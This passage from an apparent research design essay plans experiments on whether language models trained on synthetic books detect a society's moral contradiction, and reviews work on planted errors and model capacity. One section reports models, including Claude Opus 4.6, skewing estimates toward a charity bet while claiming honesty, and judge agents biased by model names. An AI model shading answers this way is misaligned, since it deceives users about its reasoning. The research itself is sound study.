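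For the neutral conflict, naturalists could write that no being with a double heart sheds its coat and that Velm have double hearts, while herders record heaps of shed Velm coat every spring. Some published experiments similarly plant conflicting facts in synthetic biographies. A model that finds the Velm coat conflict but overlooks the trade has a particular difficulty with morality. One that overlooks both probably cannot combine statements from different books at all. The match is imperfect because one counterexample refutes a law of nature, whereas breaking a law of the land does not refute it. The neutral world is therefore a fair comparison for detecting contradictions but a poor one for resolving them.

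The simplest control is to move the exception from one kind to the other. The Velm and the Orrin share every property, so swapping them changes only which name appears in the ledgers. If models condemn the sale of Velm but not the sale of Orrin, something about the names is responsible.

How much dissent to include is hard to guess. When Kumar and colleagues replaced 1% of a stream of ordinary web text with documents from the exploitative world, the model's acceptance of that world's claims rose to 64.4%, from 13.3% with web text alone. The effect of a small share may be weaker here, because their web text did not contradict the added documents, whereas 100 dissenting Velm documents would be mixed with 9,900 that take the trade for granted. It would be sensible to try 10, 100 and 1,000 dissenting documents and see where the model's answers begin to change. That would also show how many condemnations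 could be missed when checking the main world's documents without affecting the model's answers.

The experiment also needs a control for tone. Texts about exploitation are gloomy, so gloom alone might have made the models distrustful. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training two more copies on emotional accounts of good and bad luck that was nobody's fault. Neither copy adopted the exploitative world's beliefs or its suspicion of users. The equivalent precaution for the Velm world is to write accounts of Velm sales that are no sadder than accounts of sales of painless beings. They might otherwise be sadder, for reasons given under the next objection.

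### Values from the model that writes the books

Any model able to write a million convincing documents has learned from modern text, in which people overwhelmingly condemn the sale of beings that suffer. That disapproval could appear in the merchants' letters it writes. A model trained on those letters might then condemn the trade because it copied that disapproval, without inferring anything from the law.

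There is evidence that models' values influence text that is supposed to be neutral. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that would benefit the cause. In one example with a threshold of 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million spots and revised its estimate down to 36 million while insisting that its answer was honest. Many of the biases were small, and the experiments tested answers to users rather than the writing of a corpus, but an instruction to be neutral isn't enough to keep a model's values out of its text.

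The problem affects judging models too. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade responses that were all written by one model but labelled with the names of several. Every agent gave higher marks to responses labelled with a more capable model's name. If a judge's input reveals that a document is about the Velm, or which world it comes from, the judge might be similarly biased.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) raises the possibility that models writing training data could pass on their values without the developers noticing. It cites experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which models picked up traits from statistical patterns in seemingly unrelated data, which no word search or judge would catch. The effect generally appeared only when the writing model and the learning model shared a base model, so the Velm designer should choose a writing model with a different base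 model from the learner's.

A model may also exaggerate what it picks up. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that generated text tends to lose minority viewpoints, and that a model trained on it can show a caricature of the writer's social biases. Losing minority viewpoints hardly matters in a world designed without dissenters, but exaggeration could turn faint pity in 10,000 letters into open condemnation in the model's output.

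The best defence is to withhold the being's identity from the writing model. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the model had information about the world when it wrote the full text. In the Velm design, it can write the trade documents with a blank for the being's name, given only whether merchants sell the being or hire it. A program then fills in "Velm" or the name of a painless kind. Because the model writes without the name, it cannot show the Velm in particular more sympathy. Designers can confirm this by hiding the names again and training a simple classifier to tell Velm sales from sales of painless beings, which it should do no better than chance.

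The remaining problem is the natural histories, because the model writing them has to be told that a being feels pain. If it describes all 40 kinds with great tenderness, a model trained on the text might condemn any sale of them, regardless of the law. A second corpus, generated by a program from fixed sentence patterns, would show whether this matters. Such text is monotonous and would teach a poorer language, so it is better used as a check than as a replacement. If models condemn the trade only when trained on the model-written text, the tenderness is the likely cause.

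### Whether the law on pain is more than a rule

Another objection is that the law on pain isn't a moral principle for a model trained only on these books. "Feels pain" might carry no more moral weight than "has stripes", and selling a Velm might be no worse than a breach of etiquette.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) used 48 arbitrary rules, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", written so that no model could have met them in training. Two established agents followed a rule and shared their solutions to difficult exam questions only with those who also followed it. A newcomer had to work out the rule from their behaviour. Newcomers with only a memory of earlier rounds mostly failed, even when they ran on a leading model. They did better with an added component that inferred the rule and edited their messages, but they also copied habits that nobody enforced.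 They kept copying these habits even when doing so used up a limited word count, and both their accuracy and their rule-following fell.

For the Velm design, this means that a model may fail to distinguish what a society requires from what its members happen to do. But Wynn and colleagues tested what models infer from conversations, whereas the Velm law has to be learned in training. They also deliberately used pointless rules. They distinguish these "silly rules", which societies enforce with surprising vigour, from functional rules that bring benefits or limit harm, so a failure to learn "brimble" is weak evidence about morality.

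The Velm law belongs with the functional rules only if the books show that pain matters to the beings in them. These beings should avoid pain, comfort their children when they feel it, and apologise when they cause it by accident. The psychologist Elliot Turiel, in *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), describes a further mark of moral rules. Children tend to say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine. The corpus can include the same contrast by having carters stop paying a toll without blame once the council abolishes it, while people still apologise for causing pain during a year when a flood has closed the courts. Testers can then ask a model whether selling a Velm would be acceptable if the council repealed the law.

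An extra control world, in which the law says "has a striped shell" instead of "feels pain", would show how much difference the moral content makes. If models treat the two laws alike, the experiment has studied how they handle broken rules, and its results should not be called moral. The experiment tests whether a model detects that a society is breaking a principle the society itself treats as moral. A skeptic could still say that a model trained on text has no idea what pain is, whatever it answers. No corpus can refute that, but the test doesn't rely on the model knowing what pain is.

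Addressing one of the two objections makes the other worse. Every scene of comfort or apology makes pain matter more in the books, but it is also another place where the writing model's own views can enter.

### A new model or an existing one

The designer also has to choose between training a new model from random weights and giving an existing one further training. Nadăș and colleagues trained a new model. It has 51.65 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it learned Romanian entirely from about a billion tokens of translated moral fables, each built on a fixed plan. An AI judge gave its writing 4.19 out of 5 for fluency and coherence, against 4.71 for the best of the much larger models in the comparison. So a narrow, invented corpus can teach a small model to write passable prose. The tests stayed within the world of the fables and measured only language. They did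 not cover the model's grasp of right and wrong, even though every story in its training data ended with a moral.

A new model learns only from the Velm books, so it cannot pick up a condemnation of slavery from anywhere else. But those books must also contain everything else it needs, including examples of questions, so some of the everyday documents should be exam papers with answers, on subjects such as tolls and weather.

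An existing model can already answer questions and reason, and it learns readily from new documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites work by Slocum and colleagues (2025) finding that beliefs taught through synthetic documents hold more firmly than beliefs introduced by prompting or by editing the model's internals. But the existing model has also been trained on thousands of arguments against treating feeling beings as property. If it condemned the Velm trade, it might only be repeating those arguments, just as it might repeat the dissenters in historical text. Mixing planted documents into ordinary pretraining text, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* did with its moral reflections, has the same drawback. Further training can also damage the model. Kumar and colleagues report lower scores on some standard tests, and their models sometimes produced a document when the fishery simulation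 called for a decision. A short course of reinforcement learning reduced that second problem but did not eliminate it.

Success is more informative in a new model, because the checks and controls rule out most other sources of the answer. Failure in a new model is harder to interpret, since a model that writes passable prose may still be too weak to follow a question about law. Failure is more informative in an existing model, because one that can reason, was trained on modern moral philosophy and still finds nothing wrong with the Velm trade does not obviously lack capacity. Running both kinds of model on the same documents is therefore worth the extra effort, with the new models as the main experiment, because only their results can show that a conclusion came from the Velm books.

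## Varying model size, training text and reasoning training separately

Once the books are written, the designer has to choose which models to train on them. To tell a capacity limit from a structural one, the designer has to compare models that differ only in size, only in amount of training text, or only in later training.

### Crossing size with text

Developers normally increase size and text together. Training a model takes about

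*C* = 6*ND*

arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. A fixed budget *C* can pay for a large model that reads little or a small one that reads a lot. Compute-optimal training picks the combination with the lowest loss, which keeps tokens and parameters roughly in proportion. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, put the best ratio for fresh text at about 25 tokens per parameter in their own models.

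Comparing models built this way cannot separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text, so the Velm experiment trains a model of each size on each amount of text. The table shows the tokens per parameter for each combination.

| Parameters | 1 million documents (400 million tokens) | 3 million documents (1.2 billion) | 10 million documents (4 billion) | 30 million documents (12 billion) |
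|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 40 | 120 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 30 million | 13 | 40 | 133 | 400 |
| 100 million | 4 | 12 | 40 | 120 |
| 300 million | 1.3 | 4 | 13 | 40 |

The four models with 40 tokens per parameter are close to what a developer would build. The four on the opposite diagonal, from the smallest model with the most text to the largest with the least, all take the same amount of computation (7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations), so comparing them shows the effect of dividing that computation differently between model size and training text.

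The larger corpora describe the same 60 kinds of beings in the same proportions as the original million documents, so the largest contains 300,000 Velm sales. Writing the largest corpus would cost about $4,000 at the rate estimated earlier, not including any checking.

The designer trains each combination from three random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the documents. That makes 48 pretraining runs. Separate copies of each pretrained model then go through three kinds of later training, which gives 144 final models. Pretraining takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations in total, or eight days on a single chip that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

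The Velm designer should train each model size separately on each corpus size. Training each size once on the largest corpus and copying the model at intermediate points would take fewer runs, but a copy from the middle of a long run is not equivalent to a model from a finished short one, because training programs shrink their adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run. Chai and Xiong matched this decline to the length of each run, and the designer should do the same.

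The smallest models also need a small vocabulary. GPT-2's tokenizer, which many researchers still use, has about 50,000 tokens. A table storing 256 numbers for each token would take 13 million parameters, more than the entire smallest Velm model. In Chai and Xiong's grid, such tables made up 53% of the smallest model and 15% of the largest. An 8,000-token vocabulary taken from the Velm books would need about 2 million parameters.

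Size and text may also interact. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found that models memorise their training text until their capacity is full and only then begin to replace memorised detail with general patterns. The paper estimates this capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 1.1 billion bits for a model with 300 million parameters. If the Velm books contain 3 bits of unpredictable detail per token (an assumed figure), the smallest corpus holds 1.2 billion bits and the largest 36 billion. Given enough passes, the largest model could memorise most of the smallest corpus but not most of the largest. It might therefore do worse than a smaller model when both are trained on the smallest corpus, and better when both are trained on the largest.

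Published work has varied the amount of text at a nearly fixed size. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, used models with 125 million parameters, pretrained on 10 million to about 30 billion tokens, plus a model with 45 million parameters for a corpus of 1 million tokens. They trained each one to solve everyday reasoning problems, such as whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely, and tested it on problems that people had reworded. Their consistency measure is the chance that a model gets two wordings of a problem both right or both wrong. If *θ* is the share of wordings of one problem that the model answers correctly, consistency is the average over all problems of

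*θ*² + (1 − *θ*)².

A model that is 80% accurate scores 1 if it gets every wording right for 80% of problems and every wording wrong for the rest, but 0.68 if it gets 80% of the wordings of every problem right.

Consistency rose with each increase in text, steeply up to 100 million tokens and slowly after that. Elazar and colleagues found a dip in a similar series, but they tested facts and gave the models no extra training on the task. Srikanth and colleagues give good evidence that more text can improve consistency without a larger model. They used essentially one model size, so they couldn't test whether a larger model would have levelled off at the same point.

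### More documents or more repetitions

A designer short of documents could reach 4 billion tokens by repeating the original million documents ten times. Chai and Xiong tested this kind of repetition by training models of five sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, for 1 to 16 passes over their text. They compared each repeated run with a single pass over the same text and with an equally long run on fresh text. Tokens in a second pass were 87% to 102% as useful as fresh ones. The average usefulness of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes when training was short for the model's size, and after about ten when it was longest.

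The cost relative to fresh text followed a simple formula,

Δ*L* = 0.0203 *z*^1.07, with *z* = (*R* − 1)*N*/*U*,

where Δ*L* is the extra loss in bits per byte, *R* the number of passes, *U* the number of distinct tokens and *N* the number of parameters, including the token table. For ten passes over the original million Velm documents, *z* is 0.675 for the model with 30 million parameters and 6.75 for the one with 300 million. The extra losses are about 0.013 and 0.16. The larger model pays twelve times as much for the same repetition, so its detection score might stop rising merely because its text has worn out. The formula comes from web text, and Chai and Xiong found that more predictable text wears out faster, so ledgers could be worse.

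The main grid therefore uses only distinct documents. A side experiment trains on the original million documents three and ten times, to match the second and third columns of the table. This adds 24 pretraining runs. The repeats have to be spread evenly, because when Chai and Xiong replayed blocks of text several times in a row, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though the model was trained on the same documents the same number of times.

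Distinct documents may act as repetitions if the model is capable enough. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of 1,000 web texts, meaning the directions in which training on each text would push the weights. In weaker models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated texts. They were much more alike in more capable models, so the same corpus can be effectively smaller for a larger model.

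Kazdan and colleagues estimate how many independent documents *n* documents are worth as

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)/*K*),

where *K* is the number of different meanings among them and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similarly the model treats documents with the same meaning. Suppose the 2,000 accounts of the Velm's pain contain only 100 really different scenes. With *ρ* at 0.01 they are worth about 1,670 independent documents, and with *ρ* at 0.5 only about 180. (Both values of *ρ* are invented.) As models grow, the gain from extra parameters and the loss from a shrinking corpus could cancel out and look like a plateau.

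The evidence for this is uneven. Kazdan and colleagues measured the gradients directly in many existing models. To measure the damage, they trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from limited pools, and the damage was much greater in the larger models. But these models were too small to recognise paraphrases, so the experiment used exact copies instead, which probably exaggerates the effect. Nobody has shown that paraphrases alone flatten a curve at the sizes in the Velm grid, though this is most likely to happen with a synthetic corpus. In a fully synthetic corpus of 44 million documents, near-duplicates began to exceed the expected trend at about a tenth of the size at which they did in web text.

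A detection score may stay flat as model size increases because the training documents are too repetitive. The designer can test for this by keeping the number of documents fixed and raising the number of different scenes from 100 to 1,000. If the score then starts to rise with model size, the repetition caused the plateau.

### Reasoning training and room to reason

After pretraining, the designer makes three copies of each model. The first gets no further training. The second learns from 20,000 worked problems to write out its steps. The third is a control that gets the same questions and final answers, but with equally long passages of everyday description in place of the steps. If the second copy does better than the third, the steps made the difference. If both do better than the first by the same amount, the gain probably came from practice with questions.

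The problems are about tolls, weather, recipes and family trees. None mentions pain or the sale of a being. None asks whether someone's conduct breaks a rule, because that would be practice for the test. Half leave out premises that the model has already read. For instance, the toll may appear in a public notice and the weight of the miller's cart in a letter, so the model has to recall both before it can combine them.

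Every model should get the same amount of reasoning training. Srikanth and colleagues found that training on more examples of a task made their models less consistent. Models that had seen 5% of the examples or fewer gave the same answer to everything, which made them highly consistent but correct only about half the time. As models learned finer distinctions, their answers depended more on how a question was worded. If larger Velm models got longer reasoning training, an effect of the extra examples could look like an effect of size.

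Testers also have to vary how much a model may write before it answers. Reasoning training can't help much if the model must answer in one word, and a model without that training might still do better if it can write some steps first. Testers therefore run each of the 144 models three times, with no steps, with up to 60 tokens of steps and with up to 250, which requires no additional training. If a reasoning-trained model detects the conflict only when it can write steps, it is combining the premises in its own text and its default answers have not changed. If it also does better without steps, the training has changed its default answers.

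### Four scores

The test uses four scores because a single score would not distinguish a model that can no longer state the law from one that can state it but doesn't apply it.

| Score | Sample question | Credit for |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of both halves | Whom may no one sell? Does frost hurt a Velm? What do merchants do with Velm? | Knowing the law and the pain, which make up the principle's half, and the trade, which is the other |
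| Detection | Can a judge uphold the law on pain and also uphold the sale of a Velm? | Reporting a conflict for the Velm but not for other beings |
| Resolution | A sold Velm is brought before the court. How should the judge rule, and why? | Choosing one remedy that removes the conflict and keeping to it |
| Application to new cases | A ship brings a creature nobody has seen. It feels pain but cannot speak. May the captain sell it? | Answering as the model's own remedy requires |

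Testers score detection by subtracting the false alarm rate. A model that reports a conflict in 90% of questions about Velm and 85% of questions about lawful trades scores 5 points. When testers compare possible answers by probability, they also have to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer, as Krestnikov's share measure does.

Testers can also use Srikanth and colleagues' consistency measure to assess resolution. If a model frees the Velm in 12 of 20 wordings and upholds the sale in the other 8, its consistency is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. Testers count only positions that remove the conflict, because a model could be perfectly consistent without removing it, for example by always upholding the sale.

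Application is scored on whether the model's ruling follows from its remedy, so either ruling can get full credit. A model that freed the Velm because they feel pain should forbid the sale of the speechless creature from the ship, while one that limited the law to creatures that can speak should allow the sale.

Each model's training text contains only one contradiction. Asking a model about it in 500 wordings measures that model precisely, but doesn't show how a model trained from another seed would turn out. Any margin of error for the effect of size therefore has to be calculated from the differences between seeds. The designer can make the seeds more informative by choosing a different kind of being as the exception for each, which means rewriting about 2% of the documents.

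### Ruling out a lack of storage

A model that never stored the Velm's pain can't detect the conflict, however well it reasons. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of invented people, then calculated from the loss on the names and facts how many bits the models had retained. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one encounter with a fact in any wording, so a single pass through varied documents can supply a thousand. With enough exposures, *B*/1.8 parameters are enough to store a world of *B* bits.

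The 60 kinds of beings need only about 1,500 bits in all if each of their six other properties has 16 possible values. But if the society also has 400,000 named inhabitants, each with 50 bits of personal facts such as a birthplace and a trade, the world contains 20 million bits. By Allen-Zhu and Li's rule, a model needs about 11 million parameters to store it after 1,000 exposures, and about 20 million after 100. The smallest model in the grid is too small in both cases, and the other three are large enough.

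Morris and colleagues got their estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter from random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. Later estimates vary. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, and found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their larger sets. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 for another family of small models trained on random data.

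| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed for 20 million bits |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 5.6 million |
| Basareh and colleagues | 2.04–2.19 | 9–10 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 10 million (11 million to be safe) |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 20 million |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 26 million |

The figure of 2 bits has held up well for facts, but it can vary with the type of model, so a designer should measure it again by training a few models of the chosen type on random codes.

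Uninformative text can also reduce capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of it with one part of useful text, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. At that rate, the Velm world would need 400 million parameters, more than any model in the grid has. With 1,000 exposures, capacity was only a factor of 1.3 below the 1 bit per parameter reached without the uninformative text. Marking the useful documents with a special token reduced the factor of 20 to 2. In the Velm books, however, marking the legal texts would make it easier to keep the jurists apart from the merchants, so the designer should omit the mark.

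Models will probably remember the facts that the test needs, because each appears in thousands of documents even in the smallest corpus. They are far more likely to forget the inhabitants, many of whom appear only a few times. The recall score checks this directly. The designer can also cut the inhabitants from 400,000 to 40,000 and train the smallest models again. If those models get better at detecting the contradictions, they were short of storage.

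### Telling a plateau from slow growth

Suppose the detection score is about 60 points at all four sizes. This could be a plateau or a rise too slow for the experiment to detect. If models of the same size typically differ by 3 points between seeds, then with four sizes and three seeds each, the 95% interval for the change in score per tripling in size is about ±1.7 points. The grid alone therefore can't distinguish a plateau from a slow rise of 1.7 points per tripling, which would bring the score to 75 after nine more triplings, at about six trillion parameters.

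Widening the range of model sizes helps more than adding seeds. The designer could add six sizes between 3 million and 1 billion parameters in the column with ten million documents, with three seeds each. This would shrink the interval to about ±0.7 points per tripling of model size. Before training begins, the designer should state the smallest rise that would count as growth, say 1 point per tripling. The designer should then call the score flat only if the whole interval is below that threshold.

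Basareh and colleagues show how to compare possible curves. They fitted several to the same measurements and applied a lack-of-fit test to each,

*F* = [Σ*ᵢ nᵢ*(*ȳᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)² / (*k* − *m*)] / [Σ*ᵢⱼ*(*yᵢⱼ* − *ȳᵢ*)² / (*n* − *k*)].

Here *k* is the number of sizes, *m* the number of quantities fitted to the curve, *n* the total number of runs and *nᵢ* the number of runs at size *i*. The numerator measures how far the curve *ŷ* is from the average *ȳ* at each size, and the denominator measures how much the results *y* from individual seeds scatter around that average. A large *F* means the curve is further from the averages than chance would explain.

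They used this test on storage per parameter, which rose from 0.72 to 1.80 bits over their five smallest sets of facts and then stayed between 2.04 and 2.19. The test rejected a logarithm and a power law, which keep rising, but not two curves that level off. That is decent evidence of a plateau within the range they measured. The Velm grid has only four sizes, so fitting a levelling curve with three parameters, such as *a* − *bN*^(−*c*), to the four averages would leave one degree of freedom, and the test could hardly reject anything.

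Their work also shows that whether a power law fits can depend on the range tested. When they studied how wide a model has to be to memorise a given number of facts, a power law fitted well up to 6,240 facts (*p* = 0.23), but the test rejected it when they added one more point, at 12,480 facts (*p* = 0.028).

The scoring method can create both jumps and plateaus. Suppose a model gets credit only for answering ten questions in a row correctly. As its accuracy on single questions rises from 80% to 87%, 93% and 98%, its score rises from 11% to 25%, 48% and 82%. At lower levels, accuracy can rise from 30% to 50% while the score stays under 0.1%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparently sudden abilities come from scores of this kind. Testers should therefore report average accuracy on single questions and draw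 no conclusions from a flat curve near 0% or 100%.

### What a flat curve leaves open

A score can stay flat over a wide range, with narrow intervals and perfect recall, for reasons other than a structural limit, such as poor training settings. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per adjustment of the weights), their models needed as much width for facts that followed from other facts in two steps as for random facts. After a fuller search that included the penalty on large weights, the models needed less width for the two-step facts. If the team had stopped at the first search, they would have concluded that the models couldn't make use of the links between facts. The Velm designer should tune each model size separately and choose the settings by loss, because choosing them by detection score would favour settings that gave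 the hoped-for answer.

The models may also be unable to connect separate documents on any subject, and the neutral-fact world tests for this. Repeating the extended column with that world's books would show whether larger models detect the factual conflict more often. If they do, but detect the moral conflict no more often across the same sizes, a general inability to combine documents becomes an unlikely explanation.

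A model may also be able to detect the conflict but fail because the question doesn't prompt it to look for one. The elicitation check tests for this by briefly training the model on solved examples from other worlds. In one example, a guild swears never to leave the sick unattended and routinely leaves sick ferrymen alone. Each example quotes the passages it needs, because the model was not trained on those worlds' books. Half of the examples contain no conflict, so the training doesn't favor always reporting one. After perhaps 200 examples, testers ask about the Velm again without quoting anything.

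A jump from 20 to 80 points would suggest that the model already had the necessary ability but that pretraining had not rewarded using it. This would be among the best evidence the grid could produce for a structural limit of next-token prediction, provided the score before the check did not change with model size.

The check might have taught the ability instead of revealing it. Developers often do such training with an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the rest of the model stays fixed. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a capacity of about 2 bits per adapter parameter for one model, which is probably an underestimate. Even a small adapter with 100,000 parameters could therefore hold around 200,000 bits, more than enough for a new habit of comparing laws with practices. Testers can learn more by repeating the check with 20, 50, 200 and 1,000 examples. If detection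 jumps after 20, the ability was probably there before, whereas a steady climb up to 1,000 looks more like learning. Testers should also run the check on models from the world without an exception. If those models start to report a conflict over the Velm too, the examples have only taught them to report conflicts, whether or not they exist.

A failed check is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a model might have stored the law and the pain in a form that can't be extracted. Allen-Zhu and Li point to earlier experiments in which models memorised biographies that came in a single wording, and almost none of the stored facts could be extracted afterwards.

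The table below assumes that the models do not report conflicts in worlds that have none. The conclusions hold only for the model sizes and training texts tested.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Recall is poor in small models, and detection rises with size as recall improves | Capacity limit, probably of storage |
| Recall is good at every size, and detection rises with size for each amount of text | Capacity limit in combining what the model has stored |
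| Detection rises with more distinct documents but not with more repetitions | Lack of varied text, which counts as a capacity limit |
| Detection levels off or falls with size when documents repeat or resemble one another, but not when they are varied | Redundant text; no conclusion about moral contradictions |
| Moral and factual detection are both flat despite good recall | The models do not connect separate documents; no conclusion about morality |
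| Moral detection is flat and factual detection rises; a few solved examples make moral detection jump | Good evidence of a structural limit of next-token prediction: the ability is present but unused |
| Moral detection is flat and factual detection rises; the elicitation check fails | Undecided between a missing ability and an inaccessible one |
| Detection is flat after pretraining, and reasoning training raises it above the length-matched control at every size | The limit belongs to pretraining, not to language models in general |
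| Reasoning training raises detection only in the larger models | Capacity limit on learning or using the steps |
| Detection rises with size, but models that differ only in their seeds choose different remedies | Detection was a matter of capacity; the text does not determine the resolution |

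## Experiments with planted contradictions of fact

Researchers have already trained models on text that contradicts itself about mathematics, invented people and places, and which chess move to play. In most of these experiments they wrote the errors themselves, so they know how often each one occurs. The results show what a model does by default when its sources conflict.

### One right and one wrong solution

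Krestnikov's single-author preprint describes the study closest to the Velm design. His program generates 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one wrong worked solution.

The correct way to simplify 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* is to multiply out the bracket to get 6*x* + 15, then subtract 4*x* to get 2*x* + 15. In the version with random errors, the program makes an arbitrary mistake in one step and might end with 2*x* + 11. In the version with coherent errors, it applies one false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, to every problem of the same type. With this rule, the bracket always becomes 6*x* + 5 and the answer is always 2*x* + 5.

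A frequency-matching model scores 50% on Krestnikov's share measure, which adds up all the wrong solutions. If a tester counts only the slip in the training text, the score depends on the model's memory. A model that remembers the slip gives it the whole wrong half of the probability and still scores 50%. A second model that remembers only that there was some slip spreads that half over every slip the program could have made, 12 on average, and scores

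0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 92%.

The second model has only forgotten some of its training text, though it seems to strongly favor the truth. Many researchers use a still cruder score, pair accuracy, which is the percentage of problems on which the model rates the correct solution as more likely than one wrong solution. The second model would score 100%.

Krestnikov trained models of four sizes from scratch, with four seeds each, and scored them in all three ways.

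| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible slips | Random errors: share against the one slip in the text | Random errors: pair accuracy | Coherent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest model assigns 59.0% probability to the correct solutions, nine points more than frequency matching would. Its pair accuracy is 37 points above chance. For the smaller models, only one of the two measures shows any preference.

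Small models can have low shares in the first column without preferring errors, because a model that has barely learned arithmetic gives some probability to wrong answers it never saw. To estimate this effect, Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems without any errors. The correct answers should have received 100%, but they received 99.7% from the model with 86 million parameters and only 64.1% from the smallest. The effect could therefore hide a slight preference for the truth in the small models.

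A second corpus, in which the right and wrong solutions answer different problems, supports this. In that corpus, the preference appears at 12 million parameters (57.6%) and reaches 59.4% at 86 million. The preference against random errors therefore needs some minimum capacity, but that minimum is still unknown.

With coherent errors, the models show no preference for the truth at any size. The shares are a little below 50% because the false solutions are about half a character shorter on average, and shorter text gets a higher probability. When both solutions are the same length, the shares are 46.7% to 49.3%.

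The difference also appears when the models write their own solutions. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems, and those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. Some of this gap may arise because random errors split the wrong half of the probability among different answers, which makes the correct answer more likely to be the single most probable one.

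### Which errors survive

The code-length argument suggests an explanation, which is that random slips are expensive to store and one false rule is cheap. It also predicts that a longer false rule should do worse than a short one. Krestnikov tested this with a series of rules he calls a description-length ladder. In each problem the program replaced the first product *a* · *b* with

*a* · *b* + *T*[|*a*| mod *L*],

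where *T* is a fixed list of *L* numbers. If *L* is 1, every such product is wrong by the same amount. If *L* is 64, a model has to memorise 64 different amounts.

At 86 million parameters, the correct share rose as predicted, from 55.6% with one number in the list to 71.8% with 64, when scored against only the wrong answer in the text. When scored against every wrong answer the list could produce, it went from 55.6% to 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% as the list grew. The apparent rise occurred because the models had not learned the longer lists and spread their probability over the entries.

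An earlier experiment failed for the same reason. When the program chose between two false rules at random instead of always using the same one, pair accuracy in the smallest models rose from 47% to 79%, but the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from the first version of the paper: that models prefer the truth more strongly the longer the false rule is, that coherent errors beat the truth, and that the preference for truth exists at every model size. He deserves some trust for retracting his own headline results after better controls. But he designed, ran and analysed more than 500 training runs alone, so someone else needs to replicate the main finding. He has released the code and the data generators.

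The ladder's first rung, with a single number, is an unexplained exception. Its error is as coherent as an error can be, yet the correct answers got more than half of the probability at every model size, from 62.6% in the smallest to 55.6% in the largest. Unlike the other false rules, this one makes only the first multiplication wrong and leaves the rest of the solution correct. Perhaps correct multiplications elsewhere in the text make the right answer more likely, but Krestnikov offers no explanation and nobody has tested one.

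A further experiment varied how predictable the errors were. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and the training text contained one of them. In one version, the program picked this wrong answer at random. In others, the program picked it using digits of the numbers in the problem, so a model could learn which wrong answer to expect. These models had 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and a newer design, and the test used problems they had not seen.

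| How the program picked the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation on all the numbers, which no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the last digits of three numbers (two sizes only) | 47.6–48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers (two sizes only) | 48.6–49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.1–44.7% |
| One false rule for all problems, scored against its single wrong answer | 49.3–50.7% |
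| No errors in the text | 96.4–99.0% |

The correct answer lost its advantage once the model could predict the error, but it was still more probable than that error. At 474 million parameters, roughly 43% of the probability went to the correct answer, 24% to the wrong answer that the digit picked out, and the remaining third to other wrong answers. The model's arithmetic may simply have been less certain. Krestnikov can't tell, because he kept only the ratios and deleted the models, and the versions used different problems.

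None of these scores rises with size between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, and the score for coherent errors stays near 50% over almost the entire range from 3.5 million to 3.08 billion. A structural limit would produce this pattern, but these models had no reasoning training or elicitation check, and the larger ones went through less than half of their training text. The advantage over random errors may also depend on the model's design. An older design with 413 million parameters scored only 51.2%, while the newer design scored 56.8% at almost the same size.

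### Majorities and real text

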